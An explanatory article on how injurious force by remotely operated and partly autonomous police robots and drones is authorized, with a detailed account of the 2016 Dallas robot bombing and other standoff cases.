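# Authorizing injurious force by remote and autonomous police robots

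## What police robots are and who authorizes them to use force

A police robot is a ground machine or drone that does police work under remote control, under its own software, or both. Police mostly use robots to observe places such as a room where someone has barricaded himself, a roof, or the address of an emergency call. They have rarely used one to hurt a person. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried to him by a robot. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to gas a man out of a room and then drove it on top of him. Both cases appear in Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*. People steered both robots and triggered the force, so the question of who authorized it has so far been about which legislators, police chiefs, commanders and operators allowed it or could have stopped it.

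Lawyers do not agree on what a robot is. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, defines one broadly as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This definition covers both drones and ground machines, as does *Police Robots*, a set of model rules from the Policing Project, a center at New York University School of Law. A broad definition is useful here because a narrower one might leave out bomb-disposal robots, which do very little on their own but have been involved in the most serious uses of force.

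### The machines

The oldest type is the bomb-disposal robot, which runs on tracks or wheels and usually carries cameras and a gripping arm. The roboticist Robin Murphy told Kelly (2025), in the Bloomberg report *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, that bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s and that these robots became common in the early 2000s. The United States has 466 bomb squads, according to the robot maker Boston Dynamics. That figure counts teams, not robots, but it gives some idea of how widely the older robots could be spread.

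Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a 75-pound robot that walks on four legs, climbs stairs and opens doors. According to the company, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs) in the United States and Canada were using it by November 2025. Spot starts at around $100,000, and the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, police sent one in to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. They then used tear gas and arrested him.

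Small drones are far more common. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (2020) counted 1,103 American law enforcement agencies that had them. Police in Albuquerque use theirs to catch car thieves, according to Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025). Some police drones are small enough to fly through a house ahead of a SWAT team.

The fastest growth is in drones that police send to emergency calls ahead of any officer, in "drone as first responder" programs. Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first in 2018. The drone sits in a box on a roof until a call comes in, then flies a pre-programmed route to the address, as a retired California officer explains in *Drone Debrief*, an article from the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot at a desk watches the video and tells officers what it shows. According to police records cited by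 Isaacs and colleagues, Chula Vista's drones reached life-threatening calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 minutes for ground units, and operators closed nearly a quarter of calls without sending anyone.

A pilot may normally fly a drone only within sight, so a department needs a federal waiver to run a drone program from a desk. In April 2025 the FAA reduced the application to a checklist and an email. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes the result. More than 1,000 police, fire and emergency agencies had received the new waiver by February 2026, according to a list the FAA released under the Freedom of Information Act and EFF published. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, put the total above 1,100 by March.

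An FAA representative told EFF that the agency had granted 976 such waivers between 2018 and April 2025, whereas Police1, a police trade site, counts just over 50 from 2018 to 2024. The two sources are presumably counting different things. By either count, approvals have surged since April 2025, as the FAA reports more than 950 waivers in the first eight months of the new process.

Many agencies that hold a waiver, which clears them to fly, have not started a program. AH Datalytics' *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log* (2026) listed 294,652 flights from 182 agencies by early September. That count is a minimum because agencies choose which flights to publish. New programs are still opening. Tucson's police and fire departments launched theirs at the start of December 2026 and expect drones to arrive on scene in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First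 Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). A general national rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review that week, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

None of these approvals concerns force. The FAA grants a waiver when it thinks a flight will be safe for the airspace, and the waiver does not authorize police to use force against anyone below.

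### Three degrees of control

Under remote operation, a person elsewhere steers the machine and triggers any force. Most bomb-disposal robots work this way. Spot is also operated remotely, by a person with a tablet who watches live video, though the robot's own sensors help it navigate.

With software assistance, the machine does part of the work, but a person still decides whether to use force. The software may stop the robot before it hits a wall, help it grip an object, or take it to a place the operator has chosen while he watches and can override it. Drones that fly themselves to an emergency call are in this category.

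A police robot uses force autonomously when software selects the person or triggers the force without a human decision at that moment. Journalists and vendors use the word "autonomous" more loosely. The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* describes machines that navigate with AI and can follow one vehicle across a city. These drones steer themselves, but following a car is not using force on the driver. Patrolling is not using force either, and the independence of patrol robots is sometimes overstated. New York's police announced that a 400-pound robot would patrol the Times Square subway station autonomously, but observers told Governing that they rarely saw it leave its charging pad or move around without a human escort.

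Police today operate robots remotely and with software assistance, and they let software handle some movement and patrol by itself. The American robots that have killed, gassed or pinned people had a human operator. The Policing Project wants people to stay in control of every interaction with the public. The rules in its *Accountability* would let software avoid obstacles but would have people decide where a robot goes and how it treats anyone it meets, with each command logged automatically. Staffing is one pressure on that arrangement. The FAA's quick waiver is based on one pilot for each drone, but 14 agencies had separate permission by March 2026 for one pilot to fly several, and a pilot watching several screens has less attention for any one person on them.

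### Injurious, deadly and less-lethal force

Injurious force is any force that can hurt a person, from pepper gel or ramming to explosives. Police rules divide it into deadly and less-lethal force. The *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2017), a template that 11 American police leadership and labor organizations wrote and later revised, defines deadly force as force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury. Serious bodily injury means an injury with a substantial risk of death, lasting and obvious disfigurement, or extended loss of the use of a body part or organ. Less-lethal force is physical effort, short of deadly force, to control or restrain someone or overcome resistance.

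The category of force determines how much justification an officer needs. Under the template, an officer may use less-lethal force to protect someone from immediate physical harm, to subdue a person who is actively resisting or evading arrest, or to bring an unlawful situation under control. An officer may use deadly force only against an immediate threat of death or serious injury, or against a fleeing suspect in a violent felony who poses an imminent risk of either.

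These definitions are a bit awkward when applied to robots. "Physical effort" is an odd description of pressing a button, and it suggests that the drafters had in mind an officer in the same room as the suspect. The test for deadly force is easier to apply to robots because it depends on the risk to the person, not on what the manufacturer calls the equipment, and less-lethal weapons can kill. A heavy robot that pins a man by the leg may be using less-lethal force, but if it pins him by the chest, the force may be deadly.

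It also means that a purchase order doesn't show which category a robot belongs to. The Lubbock robot belonged to the regional bomb squad. According to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*, the man threw a sheet over the robot, it shook the sheet off, and the operator released the gas and then drove over him after he dropped from the window. In Los Angeles County in 2016, a robot with a claw took a gun away from an armed suspect. In June 2026, Sacramento deputies found a man with a large knife in a dark garage, taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to a drone and lifted the knife out of his grip, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). The drone hurt nobody (the man's one reported injury was a minor bite from a live police dog), but the deputies had changed what it could do in the middle of a standoff,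 and a robot can also carry an explosive.

A rule against "armed robots" would therefore miss many of the ways a robot can injure or threaten someone. The Policing Project's *Force* proposes a moratorium that covers weapons, any use of a robot, accessory or payload that is reasonably likely to injure someone, and any use of one as a physical threat. It deals separately with robots that touch people or block their way.

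### Four layers of authorization

Permission to use force with a robot comes from four places.

The first is the law, meaning the constitution, the statutes and the courts that apply them. It sets the outer limit for everyone below. There is little law on police robots. In 2023, Isaacs and colleagues counted twenty states with laws on police drones and only seven states that had addressed arming them, and they found very little law on ground robots.

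The second is the use policy, which a police department writes for itself or an elected body approves. It can be stricter than the law but not looser. California requires police to give notice and have a policy in place before they acquire drones, and to report on their use every year. In New York City, by contrast, the police bought two kinds of robot with money from forfeited property and without city council authorization. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at EFF, told Governing that most departments have no rules on robots and drones. That is an advocate's estimate, not a survey finding, but it is consistent with how sparse the legislation is.

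The third layer is the commander at the scene, who decides whether to use the robot and for what purpose. The fourth is the operator, who either triggers the force or does not.

A prohibition at any layer should be enough to bar the use of force. The case is harder when no statute or policy mentions robots. The department's general rules on force still apply, but the commander decides whether to use a robot. Isaacs and colleagues argue that police need authorization from the legislature for technology that could abridge people's rights, and that a legislature's silence does not count as authorization. Courts have ruled both ways on challenges to other police practices on this ground. Isaacs and colleagues think a court could well find that the general power to keep the peace covers bomb disposal but not robots equipped for force.

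### An invented standoff

Suppose a man with a rifle has shut himself in a ground-floor apartment. An hour ago he fired through the door at officers, and he has not answered the negotiators since. Nobody else is inside. The bomb squad has a tracked robot with an arm. Officers suggest using it to release tear gas, ram the man and pin him, or set off an explosive charge next to him.

This state's legislature could have banned weapons on police robots years earlier, but it has not. A judge could also rule the use of force unlawful, but almost certainly only afterwards, in a lawsuit or a prosecution. That would be too late to protect the man, though other departments would take notice.

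The city council could have refused to buy the robot, or bought it on condition that it handle only suspected bombs. The police chief could have written a manual that allows gas and forbids explosives, or one that requires her personal approval for an explosive charge. Neither did any of this, so the general force policy applies. If that policy follows the national template, officers may use gas because the man is resisting arrest. An explosive charge is much harder to defend after an hour of silence with no hostage. If he had threatened only himself, the template would advise against deadly force altogether.

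The lieutenant in command, who is watching the robot's video on a large screen, can refuse all three options and wait. She approves the gas and rejects the ramming and the charge. As the robot comes through the door, the man shoots at it. A shot at a human officer might justify force in return, but Isaacs and colleagues point out that a shot at a robot hardly does. Unless the bullets endanger someone outside, the police have lost only equipment, and the lieutenant has no new reason to kill him.

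The last person to consider is the operator, who steers the robot around the sofa and sees the man slumped against a wall, with the rifle out of reach. The lieutenant gave her order two minutes ago, based on different facts. The operator can hold off on the gas and tell her what he sees. (The Sacramento deputies had feared an ambush, but the man in the garage turned out to be barely conscious.) If she tells him to go ahead anyway and the gas would now be excessive, he should refuse. The template also requires every officer to intervene against another officer's excessive force when it is safe and reasonable to do so. An operator behind an armored truck would find it hard to argue that intervening was unsafe.

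## How a remotely operated robot injures a person, and where it can fail

The operator in that standoff can't see the man directly. A camera on the robot films him, and a radio link sends the picture to the operator's screen. The operator decides what the picture shows and presses a control. The link carries the command back, and the robot drives forward, releases gas or sets off a charge. Any of these steps can go wrong, and an early mistake tends to go uncorrected because the operator has little besides the picture to check it against.

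### What a robot can deliver

Few of the things a police robot can deliver are weapons in the ordinary sense. A breaching charge is an explosive for opening a door, window or wall. The blast, flying debris or a partial collapse of the building can injure people on the other side. Bomb technicians fire a disruptor at a suspect package to break it apart before it can explode. It would injure anyone in its line of fire much as a gun would.

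Irritants such as tear gas hurt the eyes and make breathing difficult, so people leave the room. The irritants affect everyone in the room, including anyone the police don't know about. Some tear-gas grenades burn as they release the gas and can set a house on fire. A robot can also injure people by electric shock. Isaacs and colleagues report that police abroad have used robots with electrically charged riot-control tools.

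A robot can also injure someone with its own weight. Large bomb-disposal robots weigh several hundred pounds, and an operator can cause such an injury by accident and without any accessory.

### The picture and the radio link

A robot's camera shows a narrow slice of a room. The operator can turn it, but he sees only one direction at a time, and it is hard to judge distance from a flat picture. Darkness and the robot's own tear gas make this worse. The camera also can't show what is behind the person in front of it, which may be the most important thing to know before setting off an explosive. If that person is standing against a thin partition, the operator doesn't know whether there is a child or a gas cylinder on the other side.

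Even with a clear picture, an operator may misjudge whether a person is a threat. The Sacramento drone pilot could see the man and his knife, but not whether he was lying in wait or barely conscious. According to NBC Palm Springs, deputies found out only after they had used a magnet on the drone to fly the knife out of the building. If the drone had carried a more dangerous payload, they would have had to decide whether to use it before they knew his condition.

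Walls, distance and interference can all weaken the radio signal. The video may then freeze, and if it shows a quiet room, the operator may not notice that the picture is no longer live. If the link drops altogether, the robot does what its makers programmed it to do. A ground robot usually stops, while a drone hovers, lands or flies home. Stopping is normally the safe choice, but it can be dangerous if the robot is on top of someone.

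A suspect can also break the link himself. In the Hyannis standoff, the man knocked Spot over, and the trooper controlling it used its self-righting function and walked it up the stairs behind him. The man knocked it over again and raised his rifle, and the robot "suddenly lost communications," according to the state police statement quoted by Police Magazine. He had shot it three times. He then fired at a second robot outside, missed, and hit a swimming pool. WHDH, a Boston television station, reported that the standoff ended without bloodshed. But the police lost one of their cameras while he was shooting, and bullets aimed at a robot can hit something else.

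Someone outside the standoff could jam the link or take it over. The Policing Project lists hacking among the objections to armed robots but gives no example, and there are no reports of hacking in the incidents described here. Encryption makes it much harder to send a robot false commands, but it does little against jamming, which only has to drown out the signal.

### Delay

Even with a good link, the robot responds to events after a delay. The camera has to capture and compress each image, the radio has to send it, and the screen has to display it. The operator then has to react, and the command has to travel back to the robot. Until it arrives, the robot continues with its previous command, and the distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the total delay.

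A drone flying at 50 miles per hour (22.4 meters per second) with a total delay of 0.3 seconds travels about 6.7 meters, more than the length of most rooms, before a correction takes effect. These figures are illustrative, and 0.3 seconds is optimistic if it includes the operator's reaction, because people need roughly a quarter of a second to respond even to a simple signal. If the equipment alone accounts for 0.3 seconds, the total delay is about 0.55 seconds and the drone travels about 12 meters.

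Once the correction takes effect, the drone needs another 50 meters to stop if it slows by 5 meters per second every second. A ground robot moving at a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second covers less than half a meter in 0.3 seconds and can stop soon afterwards. Delay is therefore a serious problem for a fast drone near people but a fairly minor one for a bomb-disposal robot, unless the robot is almost touching someone.

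A person walking normally also moves about 0.4 meters during a 0.3-second delay, so an operator who aims at the person's image on the screen is aiming at their earlier position.

### The order and its effect

Police may injure someone because of the order they give, even when the equipment works and the operator reads the situation correctly. In Bristol, Tennessee, in 2011, police were trying to arrest a man in connection with a beating death. They had already fired at least a dozen indoor tear-gas grenades into the house, according to the Bristol Herald Courier's *A year after Ellis Road police standoff little has changed*. They then placed a burning type of grenade, meant for outdoor crowds, in the grip of a bomb squad robot.

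An officer warned the command post that a pyrotechnic gas grenade could start a fire, and the commanders replied that they understood and wanted the gas, according to a Virginia officer's incident report described in *Despite Warnings, Tenn. Officers Start Home Fire With Pyrotechnic Grenade*. The officers controlling the robot repeated the warning, but the commanders ordered them to drop the grenade. Flames broke out in the house minutes later. The Bristol Herald Courier traces the order to a commander named Anderson, who was working with his department's senior officers. A lieutenant wrote that they thought the earlier gas had failed and that this type would bring the man out.

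Requiring a human operator would have changed nothing in Bristol, where there already was one and he followed orders. A rule that let the operators' objection stop the drop would have helped, as would a ban on using burning grenades indoors.

The last step is for the payload to take effect. A charge can go off early, or fail to go off and leave live explosive near the suspect and whoever has to retrieve it. The Policing Project warns that a weapon on a robot could misfire and injure bystanders, but again cites no case. In the documented cases, the more common problem is that the payload worked but did more than the police had planned, or drove people into the open, where they faced armed officers.

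### Explosive charges

In Greensboro, North Carolina, in 2012, a man fired at officers and went back into his house, and tear gas did not bring him out. The bomb squad used robots to blow the door off with a breaching charge, the purpose such charges are made for (Police Magazine, 2012). A second, smaller robot then went in, found him and let officers talk to him over an audio and video link. A police spokeswoman told the magazine that they chose robots "because they could get closer than we could safely."

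The Maine State Police used a far more destructive charge in Dixmont in June 2018. Michael Grendell, 61, had shot at a close friend, who called the police hoping to get him help for what the friend believed was a mental health crisis. Officers surrounded the house. After a night of failed negotiation, they drove an armored vehicle up to it and smashed a window to see inside. Grendell then began shooting and fired occasional rounds for about four hours.

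According to police records described by the Bangor Daily News (2018), the officers could not tell where in the house Grendell was shooting from, so the bomb team planned to bring down a wall with a charge carried by a robot. They decided to try to place the charge inside the house rather than outside, to reduce the danger to officers. They also planned to detonate the charge even if Grendell disabled the robot. Grendell shot and disabled the robot after the operator had brought it to a window with the charge in its claw. Sergeant Christopher Harriman then set off the charge, and the whole house collapsed.

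Grendell came out of the rubble and, police said, picked up a rifle and ignored orders to drop it. Officers shot him in the face and torso. He survived, but spent two months in the hospital and needed a feeding tube. In a later lawsuit, he also alleged hearing loss and cognitive damage, according to WGAN's *Maine man whose house was blown up during standoff settles suit*. It is hard to say how much of this harm came from the blast and how much from the bullets.

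It is also unclear who made the decision. The head of the state police, Colonel John Cote, called the explosives a last resort, but he did not describe how the police had decided to use them or say whether they had expected the house to fall. Grendell's lawyer believes the shot that stopped the robot saved his client's life, because the charge would otherwise have gone off closer to him. The lawyer is an advocate, but his view is plausible given the damage the charge did from where it went off. The officers who arrested Grendell could also hear and smell gas leaking from a propane tank beside them.

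According to the Bangor Daily News, the state police placed Harriman on leave with the two officers who had fired, under their protocol for officers who use deadly force. The Policing Project states that American police have not used lethal force by robot since Dallas in 2016. That is true if "lethal force" means killings, but Dixmont is a counterexample if the term means deadly force as police rules define it.

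Less than two years later, the same agency used a robot to place a charge in Hiram, Maine. The Maine Deadly Force Review Panel's *April 25, 2020, Hiram Use of Deadly Force Incident* gives an unusually full account. Reed Rickabaugh had fired a revolver when deputies came at ten at night to serve a harassment order. He later shot and disabled an armored vehicle. Negotiators left 72 voicemails. Police planned to use the robot to blow a door off the house so that no officer would have to approach it. The panel does not name the person who approved the charge, though the tactical team's commander was directing operations at the scene.

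This time the charge removed the door and did no other reported damage. About 15 minutes later, Rickabaugh came to the open doorway and fired a handgun at the robot. Within about a minute, two officers shot at him and killed him. One said he believed Rickabaugh was firing at him and his colleagues, and the other said he feared Rickabaugh would.

The blast did not hurt Rickabaugh, so a count of people injured by robots would leave him out, but the charge contributed to his death. In Greensboro, police used the open doorway to start a conversation, whereas in Hiram it gave a drunk man with untreated schizophrenia a place to shoot from, in full view of officers with rifles. The panel described the police response as a series of escalating tactical steps and noted that officers had consulted no mental health experts, even after his mother told them about his illness. Before approving a charge,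 a commander needs to ask who will be standing outside when the door comes off and what they will do if the man appears with a gun.

### Gas and weight

The man whom Lubbock police gassed and drove over with a robot in 2024 already had a bullet wound when it reached him. Officers had gone to a motel to arrest him for a parole violation, and he had fired at them. A police sniper shot him, and the officers sent in the robot because they knew he was still armed, according to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024). He shot at the robot too, but missed. The Los Angeles station attributes the decision to send in the robot to the officers as a group and names no commander.

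The local station KFYO reported that the robot then stayed on top of him until officers reached him and took him to a hospital. Press accounts do not separate any injury the robot caused from the gunshot wound, so although the Lubbock case is good evidence that police have used a robot's weight against a person, it can't reliably show how much harm that does. Using the robot this way was still risky, because several hundred pounds could be much more dangerous to a man who has just been shot than to a healthy one, and the robot's camera may not show the operator where the wound is or whether the man can breathe.

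Police in Albuquerque reportedly used a robot in 2014 to put chemical munitions into an armed man's motel room, and he then surrendered. This account is secondhand and deserves less weight than the others.

News reports often mention robots and gas together without specifying whether the robot released the gas. In Levelland, Texas, in 2021, a gunman killed the commander of a sheriff's SWAT team and wounded four other people. Police used robots and gas to get him out of the bathroom where he was hiding, and he went to the hospital with injuries, according to KTTZ (2021), a public radio station. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that police used the robots first and then the gas. Neither report makes clear what released the gas or what injured him.

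The same problem arose in Portland, Oregon, in 2025, when police used a robot, a dog and tear gas to get a man out of a tent (Shaikh, *Ore. Police Use K-9, Robot, Tear Gas to Apprehend Standoff Suspect*). Officers had backed off two days earlier because a commander thought they were agitating him. The police chief, Bob Day, said he had made the arrest a priority because the man was a danger to himself and the community. Police said the arrest did not injure the man, but a large plume of gas drifted across the street, near a school for children of all ages and within reach of people who had stopped to watch. Whether or not the robot released the gas, a robot's camera pointed at the tent would not have shown the people downwind.

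In other recent cases, ground robots prepared the way for officers or dogs to use force. In Boise, Idaho, in November 2025, a bomb squad robot secured the door of a trailer, and officers fired the tear gas themselves. The man came out and they arrested him without incident, according to the City of Boise's *Boise Police arrest suspect following trailer barricade*. In Sacramento, after the drone had removed the knife, deputies used a robot dog to clear heavy debris, then sent in the live dog that bit the man.

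## Dallas, July 2016: the first police killing by robot in the United States

On the evening of July 7, 2016, about 800 people marched peacefully through downtown Dallas to protest the police killings of Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. The roughly 100 officers on duty were not in riot gear. Just before nine, as the march was ending, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran named Micah Johnson parked outside El Centro College and began shooting police officers with a rifle.

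*Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018) reconstructs Johnson's movements from press and police accounts. Johnson killed three Dallas officers, Lorne Ahrens, Michael Krol and Patricio Zamarripa, in the first burst of shooting. He then killed a transit officer, Brent Thompson, outside the college and shot his way in. From a second-floor window he killed a fourth Dallas officer, Sergeant Michael Smith. Nine other officers and two civilians were injured. Five officers died, four from the Dallas police and one from the transit police, though the Dallas Observer later reported six dead because it counted five Dallas officers.

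Police had shot Johnson before he got inside, and officers followed his blood up the stairs. About fifteen minutes after the first shots, they trapped him in a short back hallway, where he had taken cover in an alcove behind a brick corner. Police guarded both ways out but couldn't see him. An officer coming from the stairwell would have had to cross about 30 feet of open hallway, and the door at the other end opened within a few feet of his rifle.

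Many early reports put the standoff in a parking garage. In 2018, KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* still placed the gunman there. Wanebo thinks witnesses mistook the college's loading dock for a garage. The error matters a little, because a man by himself in a garage sounds easier to leave alone than a man around the corner from officers standing behind drywall.

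### Four hours of talk

Larry Gordon, a negotiator on the Dallas SWAT team, had to shout to Johnson from about 30 feet away, and he kept moving so that Johnson couldn't aim at his voice, according to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026). Negotiators normally work by phone from a safe room. Johnson would give his name only as "X." He said he was furious about white officers killing Black men, asked how many police he had hit and claimed to have planted bombs. He and the officers exchanged fire several times.

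Gordon is Black, and once he had convinced Johnson of that, the two talked for about four hours with few pauses, but Johnson never came close to surrendering. When Gordon offered to let him speak to television crews, Johnson replied, "I've said enough with this rifle."

The police chief, David Brown, later described Johnson as delusional. Gordon, who had spent far more time talking to Johnson, found him lucid and determined. If Gordon was right, there was good reason to believe Johnson's threats to kill more officers.

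### Who proposed it, approved it and set it off

Brown said that before a press conference at around 12:30 a.m., he told his SWAT commanders to find a creative way to end the standoff without putting another officer in the line of fire. They had a plan when he came back. "They improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes," he said in CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016).

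The SWAT team had started working on the problem well before that. In *Standoff*, the journalist Jamie Thompson (2020) traces the idea to Jeremy Borchardt, who specialized in getting the team past doors and walls, often with explosives. Her earlier newspaper reconstruction drew on interviews, public documents and archival audio, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Her account of the planning follows Borchardt closely, so it is probably better evidence of what the team was thinking than of whether it was right.

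Borchardt and his colleagues first considered several other options. They decided against gas because many officers had rushed in without masks, Johnson might have brought one, and Borchardt expected him to come out shooting if the gas drove him out. The team could have fired .50-caliber rifles through the wall, but they didn't know exactly where he was and weren't certain that the building was clear of students and teachers. Bringing the ceiling down on him would have taken an enormous bomb. Officers also considered rappelling down the building or breaking in through the ceiling but decided both were too dangerous, according to the Dallas television station WFAA (2021). One of the team's robots could hold a shotgun, but it moved slowly, and Johnson might well have disabled it before it fired.

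A couple of months earlier, the federal firearms agency (ATF) had lent the team a robot that could carry explosives, and Borchardt had been using it to put small charges on doors. He reasoned that a larger charge wouldn't need precise aim if a robot could get it close to Johnson. Dallas was the first time American police used explosives carried by a robot to kill somebody. WFAA wrongly calls it the first time they had used explosives strapped to a robot at all, since they had already done so with the door charges and in the 2012 Greensboro standoff.

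Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, rejected the idea at first. The team usually measured its charges in grams, and Borchardt wanted to use a pound. Hertel worried that the blast wave would injure officers in the confined space, that they would have to back away from a man they had contained, and that Johnson might escape if the charge failed. Borchardt replied that the department's general orders let officers use any available weapon once deadly force was justified. Hertel eventually agreed and told the team to start building the device, though neither man knew whether commanders would approve it.

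Brown made the final decision, and according to Wanebo he did so while riding to Parkland Hospital to meet the families of dead officers. When they arrived, he told Mayor Mike Rawlings that he had decided to "blow this guy up." Rawlings supported him but says Brown was informing him, not asking permission. Brown therefore approved the killing from a car, perhaps half an hour or more before it happened, and relied on the officers in the building to notice if anything changed.

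The department's own robot, a 790-pound Remotec Andros bought in 2008 for bomb disposal, carried the charge. Officers loaded its arm with about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, and used a book from the college library to keep the charge steady. Police had told Johnson that the robot was carrying a phone. Gordon kept him talking, partly because the robot hummed as it moved.

Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway shortly before 1:30 a.m. He told WFAA that he watched on its camera as Johnson crouched with his rifle up and then almost lay down in front of the robot, apparently expecting officers to come in behind it. Wanebo, citing an earlier CNN report, writes that Johnson fired at the robot as it approached, but Borchardt's account doesn't mention this. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a teammate, whom WFAA doesn't name, pressed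 a backup detonator, and the explosion killed Johnson.

The failed detonator briefly left an armed man next to a live charge, which was close to what Hertel had feared. The story about the phone carried a longer-term risk. Police in Greensboro had used a robot to start a conversation with an armed man, and that is harder to do if people have reason to think police sent the robot to kill them.

### No written policy

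The department had no written policy on using a bomb-carrying robot against a suspect. When Gawker asked for one, the department answered that it had searched and found no records. A police spokeswoman said it was safe to assume that none existed, according to Gawker's *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It*. The department's 2015 force policy did have three pages on pepper spray and pepper balls and another four on Tasers.

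The city kept some operating procedures of its homeland security and special operations division secret, so a relevant document might conceivably exist. But the department said it had nothing on this use, and Borchardt's argument to Hertel relied on the general orders.

Ezekiel Edwards of the American Civil Liberties Union told Gawker that the lack of a policy was "highly concerning," although he didn't object to police using a robot where deadly force was otherwise lawful. Charles Key, a retired Baltimore police lieutenant, thought the bomb had been the only choice. He expected other departments to use the case as a model and guessed that a future protocol would tell officers to "see Dallas." The case came up when San Francisco and Oakland debated their own policies.

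### Brown's reasons

In his first public explanation, Brown said that negotiations had broken down, police had exchanged fire with Johnson, and "we saw no other option" (WGBH, 2016). He added that getting a sniper into position would have exposed more officers, according to the Dallas Observer's *Chief Brown, on CNN, Describes Choice to Use Robot to End Standoff*. He also feared that Johnson would suddenly charge and kill several officers before they could stop him. "This wasn't an ethical dilemma, for me," he said at a 2016 press conference, according to KERA News.

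While promoting his memoir in 2017, Brown described the humming robot, the distraction and the first detonator's failure, and said he would do it again "without question." He had purposely not looked at the investigative file while writing the book, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The memoir is therefore good evidence of how Brown remembered his decision, but it can't confirm that he had the facts right.

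Rawlings put more weight on the bombs. He told CBS, in an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2016), that Johnson had threatened to blow up officers, and police later found bomb-making equipment at Johnson's home. That discovery came too late to have been a reason for the decision. Police found no explosives at the college, according to Dallas Observer's *In Defense of That Killer Robot*.

### Was Johnson still an imminent threat?

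Nobody disputes that Johnson would probably have shot an officer who walked down that hallway, but people disagree about whether he was about to kill someone even if the officers stayed where they were.

Marjorie Cohn, an emerita law professor, argued that if the suspect was holed up and nobody was in immediate danger, police could have waited him out and arrested him. Common Dreams (2016), which published her view, also argued that a robot able to carry explosives could have carried tear gas, as one reportedly had in Albuquerque in 2014.

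Some of the best support for this view comes from the SWAT team. By about 10 p.m. they had Johnson "at least somewhat contained," in Thompson's words, and Hertel objected to the bomb partly because "we've got him contained now." Officers had pulled back into a stairwell with concrete-block walls, set up Kevlar panels, and placed a small robot in the hallway so that its camera would give them a second or two of warning if he came out. Johnson was wounded, and officers had both exits covered.

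The officers reply that this containment was fragile. Rifle rounds went through the drywall, and moving back to the stairwell gave the officers better cover but a worse view. When Borchardt first saw the team's position, he thought a gunfight would be a draw at best if Johnson charged. WFAA reports that the team ruled out waiting for this reason. Gordon also thinks Brown made the right decision, because the situation was becoming more volatile and Johnson had come there to die.

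These fears were reasonable. But WFAA and Wanebo both describe Johnson shooting from behind his corner, and neither describes him charging down the hallway at any point in the standoff. He might have charged at any moment, but that danger was imminent only if there was some sign that he was about to do so.

A gunfight just before the robot went in would be such a sign, or close to one. Wanebo writes that negotiations broke down and another shootout followed before police sent in the robot. Gordon, however, remembers almost continuous conversation, and he kept Johnson talking while his colleagues moved the robot into place. Both accounts could be true if the talks failed to produce a surrender but still distracted Johnson. In a 2018 interview with NBC DFW, Gordon said his task was to keep Johnson where he was until police knew what to do with him. The station added that if Johnson was talking,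 he wasn't shooting. That is the best argument for having given Gordon more time, but Johnson had told Gordon that he would die by Gordon's bullet or his own, and four hours had passed without progress, which are fair reasons to doubt that he would ever have surrendered.

The arguments for and against using gas are also more evenly balanced than either side suggests. A post on a Duke University blog, *Why didn't the Dallas police use nonlethals against Micah Johnson?* (2016), expresses doubt that police could have rigged a robot to deliver gas. CNN reported that the robot's manufacturer sold a mount for a gas dispenser, though it isn't known whether Dallas had one. The SWAT team objected that it was short of masks and that Johnson would come out shooting. The shortage explains why police didn't use gas at ten o'clock, but it is a less convincing reason for not using it at one in the morning,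 because they had hours to fetch masks. The second objection is stronger. Police might well have killed him anyway, though gas would have given him a last chance to come out unarmed.

The claim about bombs is harder to assess. The Dallas Observer's defense of the killing uses it to answer those who say police should have waited, arguing that an officer who got close to Johnson might have been blown up. But that risk is mainly a reason to stay away from him, and a pound of C-4 might also have set off any explosives he had with him. The Duke post argues more convincingly that Johnson might have been able to detonate planted bombs by pressing a button. If so, waiting would also have been dangerous, and gas might not have stopped him in time.

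On the evidence now public, the police had good reason not to send anyone down the hallway. They had a weaker case for ending the standoff at 1:28 a.m. instead of waiting a few more hours. Wanebo concluded that the killing was reckless but constitutional, though the constitutional test does not determine whether waiting would have worked.

### The grand jury and the withheld records

Dallas police investigated for a year, interviewing more than 240 people and reviewing more than 500 video files. They then handed the case to the district attorney, Faith Johnson, who is not related to the gunman. On January 31, 2018, a grand jury declined to indict any of the officers. The district attorney's office said it had presented the case as it does all police shootings. The announcement gave no reasons for the decision, so we can't tell from it whether the jurors thought the gunman was an imminent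 threat or what they made of the alternatives.

Outsiders had little chance to judge for themselves. Courthouse News reported that on July 19, 2016, the city asked the Texas attorney general for permission to withhold footage from the robot and from officers' body cameras. The police acknowledged having the videos. Techdirt's *Dallas PD Asks Attorney General For Permission To Withhold 'Embarrassing' Documents* (2016) reports that the police also argued that some of the requested information was "embarrassing," a term from Texas privacy law, but did not identify which information.

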